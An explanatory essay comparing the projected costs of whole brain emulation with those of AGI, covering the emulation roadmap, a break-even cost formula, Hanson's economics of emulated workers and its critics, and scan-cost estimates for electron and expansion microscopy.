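# The cost of whole brain emulation compared with the cost of AGI

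## What whole brain emulation is and why its price matters

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan one brain in great detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves essentially as the original does. The informal name is uploading, and an "upload" usually means the copy of a specific person. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain.

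Whole brain emulation matters economically because software is cheap to copy. One working emulation of a good engineer could be copied to make a thousand engineers, and in *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) thought the impact of copyable brains could be immense. But artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most human cognitive work and isn't copied from a brain, would be just as easy to copy and could take the same jobs. An employer choosing between the two would have little reason to pay extra for an emulation, so the price of an emulation matters mostly in relation to the price of AGI.

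Brains compute largely with neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically. When a neuron has received enough input, it fires a brief pulse, called a spike, which travels down a long fibre (the axon) to junctions with other cells, called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a figure that Schons uses in *Building Brains on a Computer*, as do most other writers on the subject. The number of synapses is much less settled. The website *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists it as still to be determined. Schons mentions that 600 synapses per neuron is roughly five to ten times too few, which would put the total between about 260 and 520 trillion.

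A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. It shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how the contact changes with learning, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (roughly, "Can you run a brain from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

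### What an emulation has to reproduce

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 paper, usually called the roadmap, which grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can mimic the low-level workings of another. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

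They gave a strict version of this in a footnote. A system has a state x and receives an input I. A rule f sets its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g sets its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the states of one system are translated into those of the other.

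If this definition is taken literally, a brain probably can't be copied. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, and in a chaotic system any small error in the starting state grows until the copy and the original diverge. But brains are noisy anyway, and people can still think. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* therefore suggested a softer test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that passed would do something the original might have done, though not exactly what the original would have done next.

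*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the roadmap's nearest successor, illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

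The cost depends heavily on what counts as a "suitable level of description". One can emulate a computer from its stored bits without modelling its electrons, because the small-scale physics does not affect the logic. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they concede that emulation is infeasible if brains lack it. They listed eleven possible levels of detail, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, answers centred on the middle of the range, between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track voltages, ion channels and chemical concentrations inside each cell. Participants thought this would require a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two expected coarser models to be enough, while two others thought the states and locations of protein complexes might matter, at least at first. Sandberg and Bostrom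 expected early emulations to need more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know what was safe to leave out. This suggests that the first emulation would be the most expensive to run.

Whole brain emulation is attractive because it does not require anyone to understand intelligence. If the model includes all the relevant parts of the brain and the right rules for how each part behaves locally, the larger behaviour should emerge even if the builders cannot explain it. They still need a good deal of low-level theory to know which data are relevant.

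### From tissue to a running model

Mapping a brain this finely destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, set it in resin, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. It can also label particular proteins, which mostly don't show up in electron microscope images.

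Software then lines up the images and traces every fibre from section to section. It sometimes fuses two neurons into one or loses a fibre halfway along, and people correct these mistakes in a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, and researchers add estimates of each cell's type and of the chemical each synapse uses.

To turn the connectome into a running model, builders give every neuron an equation. In one of the simplest, the neuron adds up incoming current, leaks some of it, fires when the total reaches a threshold and then resets. More elaborate equations divide the cell into compartments and follow its ion channels. Both kinds contain quantities such as thresholds, time constants and synaptic strengths, and the best source for their values is recordings of living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that builders use some of this data to set the values and the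 rest to check whether the finished model behaves as the animal's brain did. A computer then runs the whole model, ideally with a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Microscopes can scan dead tissue for as long as necessary, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammalian brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. To emulate a human brain, researchers would therefore have to infer much of the missing information from its structure, using rules learned from small animals.

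Researchers disagree about how much of the brain's structure an emulation must include. David Dalrymple, who presented an uploading plan at the 2023 workshop described below, set out the usual argument for including less in a later dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. The argument is that people react quickly, so their neurons must respond even faster, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. The rest of the signaling must therefore be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so the information processing must happen in membranes and synapses, and an emulation can ignore most of the cell's other machinery. But Dalrymple thought people often concluded too much from this argument. Membranes contain many kinds of protein that shape the signal, and he doubted that a scan recording only the shapes and connections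 of neurons would capture what a person has learned.

### Whose brain, and can it learn?

"A working human brain model" could mean several different things. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, from an individual emulation, which also keeps most of the memories and skills of the particular brain that was scanned. They also describe a role-fit emulation, which can fill a social position such as an ordinary job, and a personal identity emulation, which is a continuation of the original person. They do not examine these last two, or whether an emulation would be conscious, because they consider these subjects too poorly understood, and they acknowledge that it is not obvious how the criteria relate.

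Whether an emulation can learn is a separate question from whose brain it copies. In a frozen model the synapses never change, so it might respond quite normally for a while but form no lasting memories. In a plastic model, connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear as they do in life. Not all specialists include plasticity in the definition. Zanichelli and colleagues leave it out of their minimum requirements for an emulation, which are nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, at least a simple spiking model of each neuron, and the right timescale. Schons, one of those colleagues, includes it when writing on his own about what any viable emulation must have.

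The requirements for an emulation depend on its use. For much of neuroscience, such as testing how a circuit responds to a drug over a few seconds, a generic model that doesn't learn might be enough. Someone who hopes to survive death would need an emulation that has their own memories and character and can go on learning. The copy would also have to be them, and whether it would be is a philosophical question.

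Work is an intermediate case, and the one that bears most directly on price. A generic emulation with a full capacity to learn could presumably acquire a profession, but someone would have to pay for its education. Copying a person who already has the skills avoids that expense, so employers would probably want individual emulations even if they cared nothing for the person's childhood memories. A frozen emulation, which can't learn, might manage short, self-contained tasks, but it could not get to know a project over weeks, as much skilled work requires.

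Using uploads to make AI safer requires preserving a person's character, since the hope is usually that a copy of a trustworthy person would also be trustworthy. This may be a stricter requirement than preserving skill, because a slightly worse programmer is still useful, while a slight change in conscience might defeat the purpose. Uploads that do AI safety research also have to be able to learn.

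### The 2023 workshop and Cannell's constraint

Safety concerns brought emulation back into discussion. In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, invited thirty researchers to a two-day workshop in Oxfordshire, chaired by Allison Duettmann and Anders Sandberg. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), people had generally assumed that emulation was a long way off and had been very unsure about AGI. Many then came to expect AGI sooner, which led some to ask whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation, so that software minds with human values would exist before, or alongside, AI systems that lacked them. The organisers attached three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, emulation research must respond to extra effort, and the acceleration must not create new risks or ethical problems.

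The economist Robin Hanson told the participants that if emulations became cheap, the economy might consist mostly of copies of the most productive humans, working long hours for subsistence wages. Jacob Cannell, of the company Vast.ai, addressed the cost of emulation in his talk *WBE: The Economic Parity Challenge* (2023). He gave two motives for pursuing emulation, personal survival and the use of uploaded brains as workers. He argued that emulation is economically viable only if its total cost is no higher than that of AGI. He divided the cost of emulation into scan, imaging and run costs, and focused on imaging, which he compared with the cost of training AGI.

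The published summary of the talk is a single paragraph with no figures. It does not define "scan" or "imaging", and the distinction is unclear because imaging is ordinarily part of scanning. An AI developer pays for training before a system can do any work, so the comparison with training suggests that Cannell may have used "imaging" to mean the whole effort of getting a functioning mind out of a brain, but that is a guess.

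The total is clearer when divided by stage of the pipeline. *Scan cost* covers all the physical work on one brain, from preservation to the stored raw images. *Model-building cost* covers everything needed to turn those images into a model that runs: tracing, proofreading, and finding the rules by which the neurons act. *Run cost* covers the computing for one hour of work. Model building should be listed separately because Cannell's three headings, at least as summarised, have no obvious place for it, and Michael Andregg, who spoke at the same workshop about computing requirements, complained that people often overlook it.

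The summary also uses the name "economic parity challenge" for a different claim. Cannell suggested that costly uploads might be necessary to make sure that AGI behaves as people want and to avoid "negative influences from humans". On this view, a few uploads could be worth buying at a loss, because AGI would afterwards take over the work without inheriting people's undesirable traits. The summary doesn't explain how the uploads would shape the AGI, or why good traits would pass to it but bad ones would not. Cannell's own long-term hopes mostly run the other way, with AI leading to uploading. He writes in the biographical note for the talk that his medium-term aim is friendly AGI, and that a benevolent superintelligence could then develop the advanced uploading technology he wants.

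Others think the cost constraint will never be met. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, and that the safety argument for them is also weak.

### The field in late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues counted fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation in 2025. Complete connectomes existed only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies, and the largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Human-scale simulations have run on supercomputers, but with largely guessed wiring. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and parts of the press began to talk of uploading minds. Троицкий вариант — Наука cautions that the simulated fly's behaviour comes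 partly from measured wiring and partly from what engineers added. (Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, holds equity in the company.) The newest large project is a "digital twin" of the human brain, which Stanford University announced on 2 November 2026 (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). Over five years, the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. It will use magnetic resonance imaging and magnetoencephalography, neither of which can resolve single neurons across the brain, so the result would be a simulation in the roadmap's sense rather than an emulation. A recent review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues, covered by The Brighter Side of News in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, identifies measurement, more than computing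 power, as the main obstacle to copying a particular person's brain.

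## What economic parity with AGI means

Cannell's condition was that emulation must cost no more in total than AGI. Whether it holds depends on how much work the buyer wants, because both technologies have a large upfront cost and a further cost for each hour of work. If emulations turned out to be cheaper to set up than AGI but more expensive to run, they could cost less for a small job but more for a large one.

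### The break-even formula

The algebra below is an original reconstruction of the condition in the Foresight Institute summary, and Cannell may have had something different in mind.

Suppose a buyer wants H hours of skilled cognitive work. If emulations do the work, the total cost is

F + b(S + M) + R·H

and if AGI does it, the total cost is

T + r·H

where

- F is the cost of research that the field pays for once, however many brains it copies
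- b is the number of different brains that go through the process
- S is the scan cost of one brain
- M is the model-building cost of one brain
- R is the run cost of an emulation, per hour of work
- T is the cost of developing AGI
- r is the run cost of AGI, per hour of work

The two options are at parity when these totals are equal. Emulation is viable in Cannell's sense when the first total is no larger than the second.

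The number b is the number of brains scanned, not the number of workers. Running another copy of an emulated brain takes more computing but no second scan, so a workforce of a million could have b = 1. An hour of work means the amount a competent person gets done in an hour, however long the machine takes. Counting machine time instead would make the comparison nearly meaningless, since an AI system might draft a contract in a minute.

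The line between F and M is less clear. Model building includes finding the rules by which neurons act, a step called functionalization. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in these rules, so the field would pay for most of functionalization once. That works best if researchers derive the rules by simulating molecules, because they could then rerun the same software with a new person's proteins. If they instead rely on experiments with cultured neurons, each new person might require some new experiments, which would move part of the cost from F to M.

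Emulation is cheaper than AGI when

F + b(S + M) + R·H < T + r·H

or, with the terms in H on one side, when

(R − r)·H < T − F − b(S + M)

The right-hand side is the development cost of AGI minus all the fixed costs of emulation. If an emulation costs more per hour to run than AGI does (R > r), dividing by R − r gives an upper limit on the amount of work:

H* = (T − F − b(S + M)) / (R − r)

Emulation is cheaper below H*, and AGI is cheaper above it. If the fixed costs of emulation are also at least T, H* is zero or negative and emulation is never cheaper.

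If emulations instead cost less per hour (R < r), larger jobs favour them more. They are cheaper from the start if their fixed costs, F + b(S + M), are below T. Otherwise, they become cheaper once H exceeds (F + b(S + M) − T) / (r − R). If run costs are equal, only the fixed costs matter.

As an example, with invented numbers far too small to be realistic, suppose AGI costs $10 million to develop and $1 an hour to run, while emulation has fixed costs of $4 million and costs $3 an hour to run. Then H* = ($10 million − $4 million) / ($3 per hour − $1 per hour) = 3 million hours.

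| Hours of work | Total cost with emulations | Total cost with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $7 million | $11 million |
| 3 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| 10 million | $34 million | $20 million |

Three million hours is about what 1,500 full-time employees work in a year. A buyer who needed fewer hours than that would choose emulations, and one replacing a large workforce would choose AGI. The world's workers work several trillion hours a year, and at that scale even a trillion-dollar development bill adds less than a dollar to the cost of each hour. So for labour in general, running costs matter far more than fixed costs.

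If the price of computing halves, R and r both halve, and H* in the example doubles to six million hours, so emulation stays competitive for larger jobs. But if emulation's fixed costs were already above T, a fall in price that cuts both run costs by the same proportion leaves it more expensive at every scale.

Employers can also hire people. Emulations that cost less than AGI but more than human employees would still have no buyers, so parity with AGI is necessary but not sufficient for a market in emulated labour.

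### Why it matters which comes first

The formula treats both technologies as things that nobody has paid for yet. Once AGI exists, its development cost is sunk: the money has gone, and no later decision can bring it back. A buyer who already has access to AGI compares the full cost of emulation with r·H alone, and emulation is cheaper only if

F + b(S + M) + R·H < r·H

Once AGI has been built, emulation is cheaper only if its hourly cost, R, is below AGI's, r, and the hourly saving repays the fixed costs. In the example, R is $3 and r is $1. Emulation was cheaper for jobs under three million hours when AGI still had to be built, but with AGI already built, it isn't cheaper for any job.

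If emulations came first, they would have the advantage instead. The $4 million would already have been spent, and switching to AGI would mean spending another $10 million to save $2 an hour. That would be worthwhile only above five million hours of work, rather than three million. Emulations would therefore remain in use somewhat longer, but an economy that needed more work than that would still switch.

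AI developers charge more than r because they have to recover T, so an emulation company might hope to undercut them and still make a profit, even with R above r. That seems a poor investment, because the AI developer could cut its price to just above r and still cover its running costs. An investor who foresaw this would not pay for the scan. A stronger objection is that AI companies keep spending money to train new models, but emulations would have to compete with the best existing model, whose development has already been paid for.

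AGI looks much more likely to come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, with human emulations arriving afterwards. It also assumes that AI would do much of the work of building emulations, by tracing neurons, designing experiments and improving simulations. If emulations depend on AGI in this way, T has to be spent in either case, so it cancels from both sides and leaves the same condition as before. That condition is hard to meet if the paper's estimate of R, around $40,000 an hour, is anywhere near right.

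Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, is less sure that AI will be cheap. It suggests that scaling up AI to do research may be less cost-effective than hiring human researchers. Further progress towards AGI would then depend on new ideas, some of which might have to come from the brain, so it regards work on emulation as a sensible hedge. This is partly a claim that r will stay high. If true, it is a good reason to study brains but a weaker reason to expect a market for emulated workers, because they too would have to be cheaper than human researchers.

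### What Cannell may have meant by "imaging"

Run cost, one of Cannell's three headings, is plainly R. How scan and imaging correspond to S and M depends on what he meant by "imaging", which has two plausible readings.

In neuroscience, "imaging" usually means microscopy, and other talks in the Foresight Institute workshop report use the word this way. Logan Collins of Washington University, for example, discussed imaging a whole human brain in about a year with intense X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. If Cannell followed this usage, his "scan" would presumably mean preparing the tissue and his "imaging" would mean photographing it, and both would belong to S.

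In computing, an image is a file that holds the complete state of a machine, so that another machine can load it and continue from that state. Imaging a brain in this sense means producing the software copy, which would be mostly M, possibly with F included.

| Cannell's heading | If "imaging" is microscopy | If "imaging" is making a software image |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Preserving, cutting and staining the tissue (part of S) | All of S |
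| Imaging | Photographing the tissue and storing the pictures (the rest of S) | M, and perhaps F |
| Run | R | R |
| No heading | M and F | Nothing, or F |

The computing sense fits Cannell's comparison with AI training better. Training turns a large amount of data into a working system, and model building does much the same with brain images. Both also use a great deal of computing. Microscopy is expensive too, but otherwise has much less in common with training. However, the summary describes Cannell in the third person, so the wording may not be his.

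The total is the same on either reading, because the formula adds S and M. The readings differ in which cost he thought would decide the matter. On either reading, comparing the cost of imaging with the cost of training isn't enough to decide it unless emulations and AGI cost about the same to run.

### Paying to survive

Cannell gives two motives for uploading, survival and labour, and parity with AGI matters only for labour. Someone who wants to go on living as an upload can't get that from AGI at any price, so their choice depends on whether they can afford the procedure and think it worth the money.

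A person who wants a single continuing life, though, has to pay all of S and M, plus some share of F, while an employer can spread the cost of one scan over a million copies. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, one of the most optimistic speakers at the Foresight Institute workshop, thought a full scan was possible for under $100 million. Very few people could pay even that.

After the scan, the upload has to pay R for every hour of life. If R is above r, the price of AI, the upload can't cover this cost through ordinary cognitive work, because no employer would pay more than r for it. It would have to live on savings or charity.

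An emulation could also reduce its costs by running slowly. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes an emulation that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has $10 in the bank. Invested at 1%, the $10 earns ten cents a year, enough to run the emulation at a thousandth of normal speed for as long as the investment lasts. It would experience about a week every twenty years. Hardly anyone would choose this, but an emulation that only needs to survive can accept a slower speed to save money, which an employer with a deadline can't do.

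A survivor can also have their brain preserved now, paying only for preservation and storage, and wait to have it scanned until S and M have fallen. Waiting reduces the risk too. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the first technicians later discover that they failed to record something important, they can't scan the brain again.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains are in cold storage in the hope of later revival. He saw the need for legal permission to dissect their brains and experiment on them as the obstacle, and suggested that patients might want to grant it explicitly. It isn't obvious that patients should be eager to go first, though those who doubt that their storage will last have the most to gain from an early attempt.

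### Hanson's economics of emulated workers

Robin Hanson gave the best-known account of emulations as workers in that 1994 essay, and expanded it into a 2016 book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation). He assumed that human-level AI is so hard to write that computers become powerful enough to run an emulated brain well before anyone can program them to think like a person. Human labour would then still be scarce and valuable when the first emulations appear, so making them would be very profitable.

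Hanson used the example of an uploaded contract lawyer to explain how copying lowers wages. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on the wages it could earn. She might agree even if the copy began life in debt for its own hardware, provided that lawyers' wages were high enough to repay the loan. As long as wages stay that high, the same reasoning supports making more copies, and each new lawyer pushes the wage down. The process stops near the lowest wage that any uploaded lawyer will accept.

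The result is the same even if only a few uploads are willing to take part, as long as there are too many of them to agree among themselves to keep wages up. By the end, there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those working are copies of one person.

Slate Star Codex points out that employers gain nothing by copying any but the best workers in a field. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, particularly if making a new upload cost far more than copying an old one. In the formula, b would then be a few dozen. Expensive scanning would help keep b low by giving employers a reason to retrain the uploads they have.

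In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson broke the wage for each type of job into three parts:

- the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em
- the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job

The training cost per worker falls quickly as the number of copies grows. If a training course costs $1 million and a million copies share the expense, it adds a dollar to the lifetime cost of each worker. The rest of the price is the hardware plus a margin that depends on competition. That margin could be substantial for a time. Hanson compared trained uploads to commercial software, which companies often sell well above the cost of one more copy to recover what they spent writing it, and he expected some families of copies to limit their own numbers for the same reason.

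Copying also greatly reduces the computing time spent on rest. Alexander describes an emulated surgeon who doesn't need to remember anything from one day to the next. The hospital saves her state after a good night's sleep, runs a copy until it tires, then deletes it and starts another from the saved state, so it only has to run one night's sleep. Or a company could keep one em permanently on holiday, make a thousand copies of it each morning, work them for 24 hours and delete them. About 99.9% of its ems would be working at any moment, and all of them would remember a life of leisure.

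Hanson pointed out a limit to this when a reader on Econlib (2016) asked why anyone would leave an em running after it finished a task. He replied that workers in many jobs get better as they learn about their customers, tools and suppliers. An employer that deletes its ems every evening loses that knowledge.

With few brains, very many copies and strong competition, the price of an hour of emulated work falls towards R. The same competition among AI systems would push the price of their work towards r. In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, Dourado thinks Hanson gets this part of the economics exactly right, with the wage equal to the cost of renting a machine to do the same job, though he suspects that behavioural factors could alter the wider scenario. Hanson's model therefore leads to the same conclusion as the sunk-cost argument, that emulated workers keep their jobs in the long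 run only if R is no higher than r. Hanson accepted this in 1994, when he wrote that the upload era would be over once human-level AI was available at competitive hardware costs.

### Criticisms and replies

The economist Bryan Caplan published ten objections to the book, several of which affect the cost of emulated labour. In one, he asked why owners who can torture or delete their ems would rely on wages. Hanson replied, in a response Caplan quoted in a second Econlib post (2016), that slaves have rarely been very productive and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He thought ems were better compared with the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that fear doesn't drive those people.

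Caplan replied that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they did complex work quickly under threat of execution. He added that threats work best when the owner knows exactly how much each worker can do, as an owner of copies would. The evidence seems to me to favor Caplan, but the dispute makes little difference to the price. A slave costs R to run, and a free em under Hanson's assumptions earns only slightly more than R. Slavery would therefore save the owner very little, though the moral difference is enormous.

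Caplan also argued that employers would copy the most docile people available, humble workaholics with hardly any private life, and that a world of such ems would look much like a world of AI. Alexander expected employers to go further and alter the copies, with the equivalent of highly targeted stimulants or with direct control over the brain's reward centres, until they thought about nothing except their task.

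Hanson replied to Alexander in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that many apparently wasteful habits make people more productive. Breaks improve performance even in well-motivated workers, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who manage their relationships and office politics often do better than people who attend only to the immediate task. He expected competition to repair and repurpose these parts of the mind, not discard them. If Hanson is right, a useful emulation has to run most of the brain, including parts that an AI designer could leave out. If Alexander is right, there is more room to cut costs, but each cut makes the emulation less distinct from AI.

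Hanson and Caplan disagreed most sharply about growth. Hanson's working estimate was that an em economy would double every month. He reasoned that factories today can produce machines equal to their own in about one to three months, and that the earlier transitions to farming and industry had each sped up growth by a large factor. Caplan called this the craziest claim in Hanson's book, because zoning, regulation, scarce resources and any task that ems did badly would slow growth. Hanson replied that one could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier transitions. Caplan still put the chance of monthly doubling at no better than one in a million, even if ems arrived.

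This matters for parity because it determines H. An economy that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after a year, so any plausible scanning bill would be negligible. If growth is closer to what Caplan expects, investors would need much longer to recover the fixed costs, and better AI might arrive first.

Investors would also need to keep what they owned. Fast ems could live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Caplan calculated that if each em generation had even a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would therefore add up to about 40% per calendar year. Hanson said he had offered only a reasonable hope that humans would keep their wealth.

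The most damaging criticism today is of the premise that emulations will come before AGI. In his talk *The Age of Em*, which shares its title with his book, Hanson described asking experienced AI researchers how far their field had come in twenty years towards human-level ability. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no acceleration. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries in total, whereas Hanson expected emulation in roughly one century.

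On Slate Star Codex, Alexander objected that Hanson had relied on informal conversations about AI instead of formal surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in under fifty years. He added that Hanson had accepted the word of a few enthusiasts about brain emulation and had not asked neuroscientists. Alexander also noted that engineers have usually built something new before they understood the biological version, as with cars, which don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which didn't flap its wings.

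Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he claimed expertise about what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change, and less about how likely that was. This is a fair defence of the book as a conditional forecast, but it offers little support for the condition, and events since 2016 have mostly favoured Alexander. If AGI arrives first and is cheaper to run, Hanson's reasoning about wages still applies, but it leads to a wage of r, and an emulation that costs more than r to run couldn't cover its costs. Emulations would then find work only with employers who specifically wanted a human mind, or a particular person's, and would pay extra for it.

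## What it costs to scan a human brain

The scan cost, S in the break-even formula, depends mostly on how long the microscopes take. Published estimates for one human brain run from under $100 million to about $100 billion.

Scanning work is measured in voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, connectomics researchers usually ask for voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across so they can see synapses properly. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and anyone who loses track of one also loses every synapse further along it.

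An average brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, so the whole brain contains

1.2 × 10⁶ mm³ × 10¹⁵ voxels per mm³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

The number of voxels is inversely proportional to the cube of their width. Voxels of 20 nanometres, at the coarse end of the range, would cut both the count and the imaging time eightfold compared with 10-nanometre voxels.

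### Electron microscopy

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones, which scan neighbouring patches of tissue at the same time. In short bursts they can record 3.6 billion voxels a second. Over months of continuous running, with breakdowns and sample changes, Zanichelli and colleagues put the effective rate at 100 to 200 million. At the higher figure, a human brain takes

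1.2 × 10²¹ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds, or about 190,000 years

That is 190,000 microscope-years: one microscope running for 190,000 years, or 190,000 microscopes running for one.

An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each one lasts five years, 38,000 of them could scan a whole brain in that time, at a total cost of $38 billion to $760 billion. The usual order-of-magnitude estimate of $100 billion implies a purchase price of about $1.3 million per microscope. That is low for this class of machine, since Zanichelli and colleagues describe the fast multi-beam systems as scarce and multi-million-dollar.

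Other estimates for the same work are higher. Schons gives the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for imaging a mouse brain as $200–300 million, which scales by volume to $480–720 billion for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also quote running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, which would bring the cost of 190,000 microscope-years to between $1.7 trillion and $8.3 trillion. Those rates presumably include staff and idle time at small facilities, and an operation with tens of thousands of machines ought to have lower hourly costs. Still, $100 billion looks optimistic for electron microscopy at 10 nanometres, and a few hundred billion seems more likely at present prices.

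The estimate of microscope time could be too low too. At 200 million voxels a second, scanning a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres takes about 80 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues, extrapolating from an Allen Institute project that runs two 91-beam microscopes, expect that scanning a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. That is 200 to 250 microscope-years, around three times as many.

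Cutting one human brain into sections 30 nanometres thick would produce about 40,000 square metres of tissue, enough to cover between five and six football pitches. Technicians would have to keep nearly all of the sections, because an axon one millimetre long passes through tens of thousands of them.

Even at this cost, the images would not show most proteins, including the receptors at each synapse. According to Foresight Institute, David Dalrymple listed electron microscopy with lipid staining among the approaches he thought would not work for uploading at the 2023 workshop, and preferred expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies.

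### Expansion microscopy

*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* introduced LICONN, the method that makes light microscopy a serious alternative to electron microscopy. The researchers swelled a piece of mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction, stained its proteins densely, and photographed it with a standard confocal microscope. This let them resolve details about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth. Zanichelli and colleagues say the resulting reconstruction is comparable in accuracy to the best electron microscopy reconstructions.

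The piece measured about 0.001 cubic millimetres, and imaging it took 6.5 hours. For a human brain, that gives

(1.2 × 10⁶ mm³ ÷ 0.001 mm³) × 6.5 hours = 7.8 × 10⁹ hours, or about 900,000 years

LICONN records about 17 million voxels a second, roughly a twelfth of the rate of the fastest electron microscopes. Its voxels are somewhat larger, so it needs fewer of them, and it takes nearly five times as long to scan the same volume.

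The microscope limits this speed, and faster microscopes exist. ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope, lights up one thin plane of tissue at a time and photographs the whole plane at once. It records 946 million voxels a second, 56 times the LICONN rate, and costs about $175,000 to $250,000. If it could produce images as sharp as LICONN's, scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would require about 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $2.8–4 billion.

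Nobody has yet combined these optics with this resolution. ExA-SPIM reached its speed on tissue expanded only fourfold, with a resolution of 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth. The smallest volume it could distinguish was more than 2,000 times larger than LICONN's. Expanding the tissue 16-fold would improve the resolution of the same optics to about 60 nanometres sideways and 190 in depth, which is still too coarse to follow the thinnest axons through densely packed tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a new custom lens that, with up to 12-fold expansion, should reach 50 to 150 nanometres sideways, which they consider not far from what dense reconstruction requires.

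Brightness is another obstacle. *Rapid lightsheet fluorescence imaging of whole Drosophila brains at nanoscale resolution* points out that expansion spreads the fluorescent dye through a larger volume. The microscope therefore has less light to work with, and the dye may bleach before imaging is finished. The LICONN sample grew about 3,700-fold in volume, compared with 64-fold for fourfold linear expansion. With the same amount of dye, each of its voxels would be nearly 60 times dimmer than at fourfold expansion. Denser staining can make up some of this, but probably not enough to keep the full 56-fold gain in speed.

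The $4 billion figure is also based on using the microscopes for only one year. If the scan took five years, 3,200 machines would be enough, and they would cost $560–800 million before maintenance. The electron microscopes for a five-year scan would cost $19–380 billion, also before maintenance. So if the faster optics can be made to work, expansion microscopy is at least twenty times cheaper, and possibly several hundred times cheaper.

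### Tissue handling

Expanding a 1.2-litre brain 16-fold in each dimension would produce nearly 5,000 litres of gel. Technicians would have to process it in pieces, and one-millimetre cubes are a convenient unit for costing. The brain would yield 1.2 million cubes, each expanding to 16 millimetres on a side.

Technicians have to embed each cube in gel, break up the proteins that hold it together, let it swell in water, embed it again, swell it further, stain it and mount it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a similar protocol takes four to five days, most of it waiting. To finish in a year, the laboratory would have to start about 3,300 cubes a day and would have around 15,000 in preparation at any moment. Those would amount to only about 60 litres of gel, so space isn't the difficulty.

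Labour is also manageable. If each cube needs an hour and a half of hands-on work, the total is 1.8 million hours, or about 1,000 person-years. Several rounds of staining might raise this to 1,700. At $100,000 per person-year, the labour would cost $100–170 million, and robots could presumably do much of the work.

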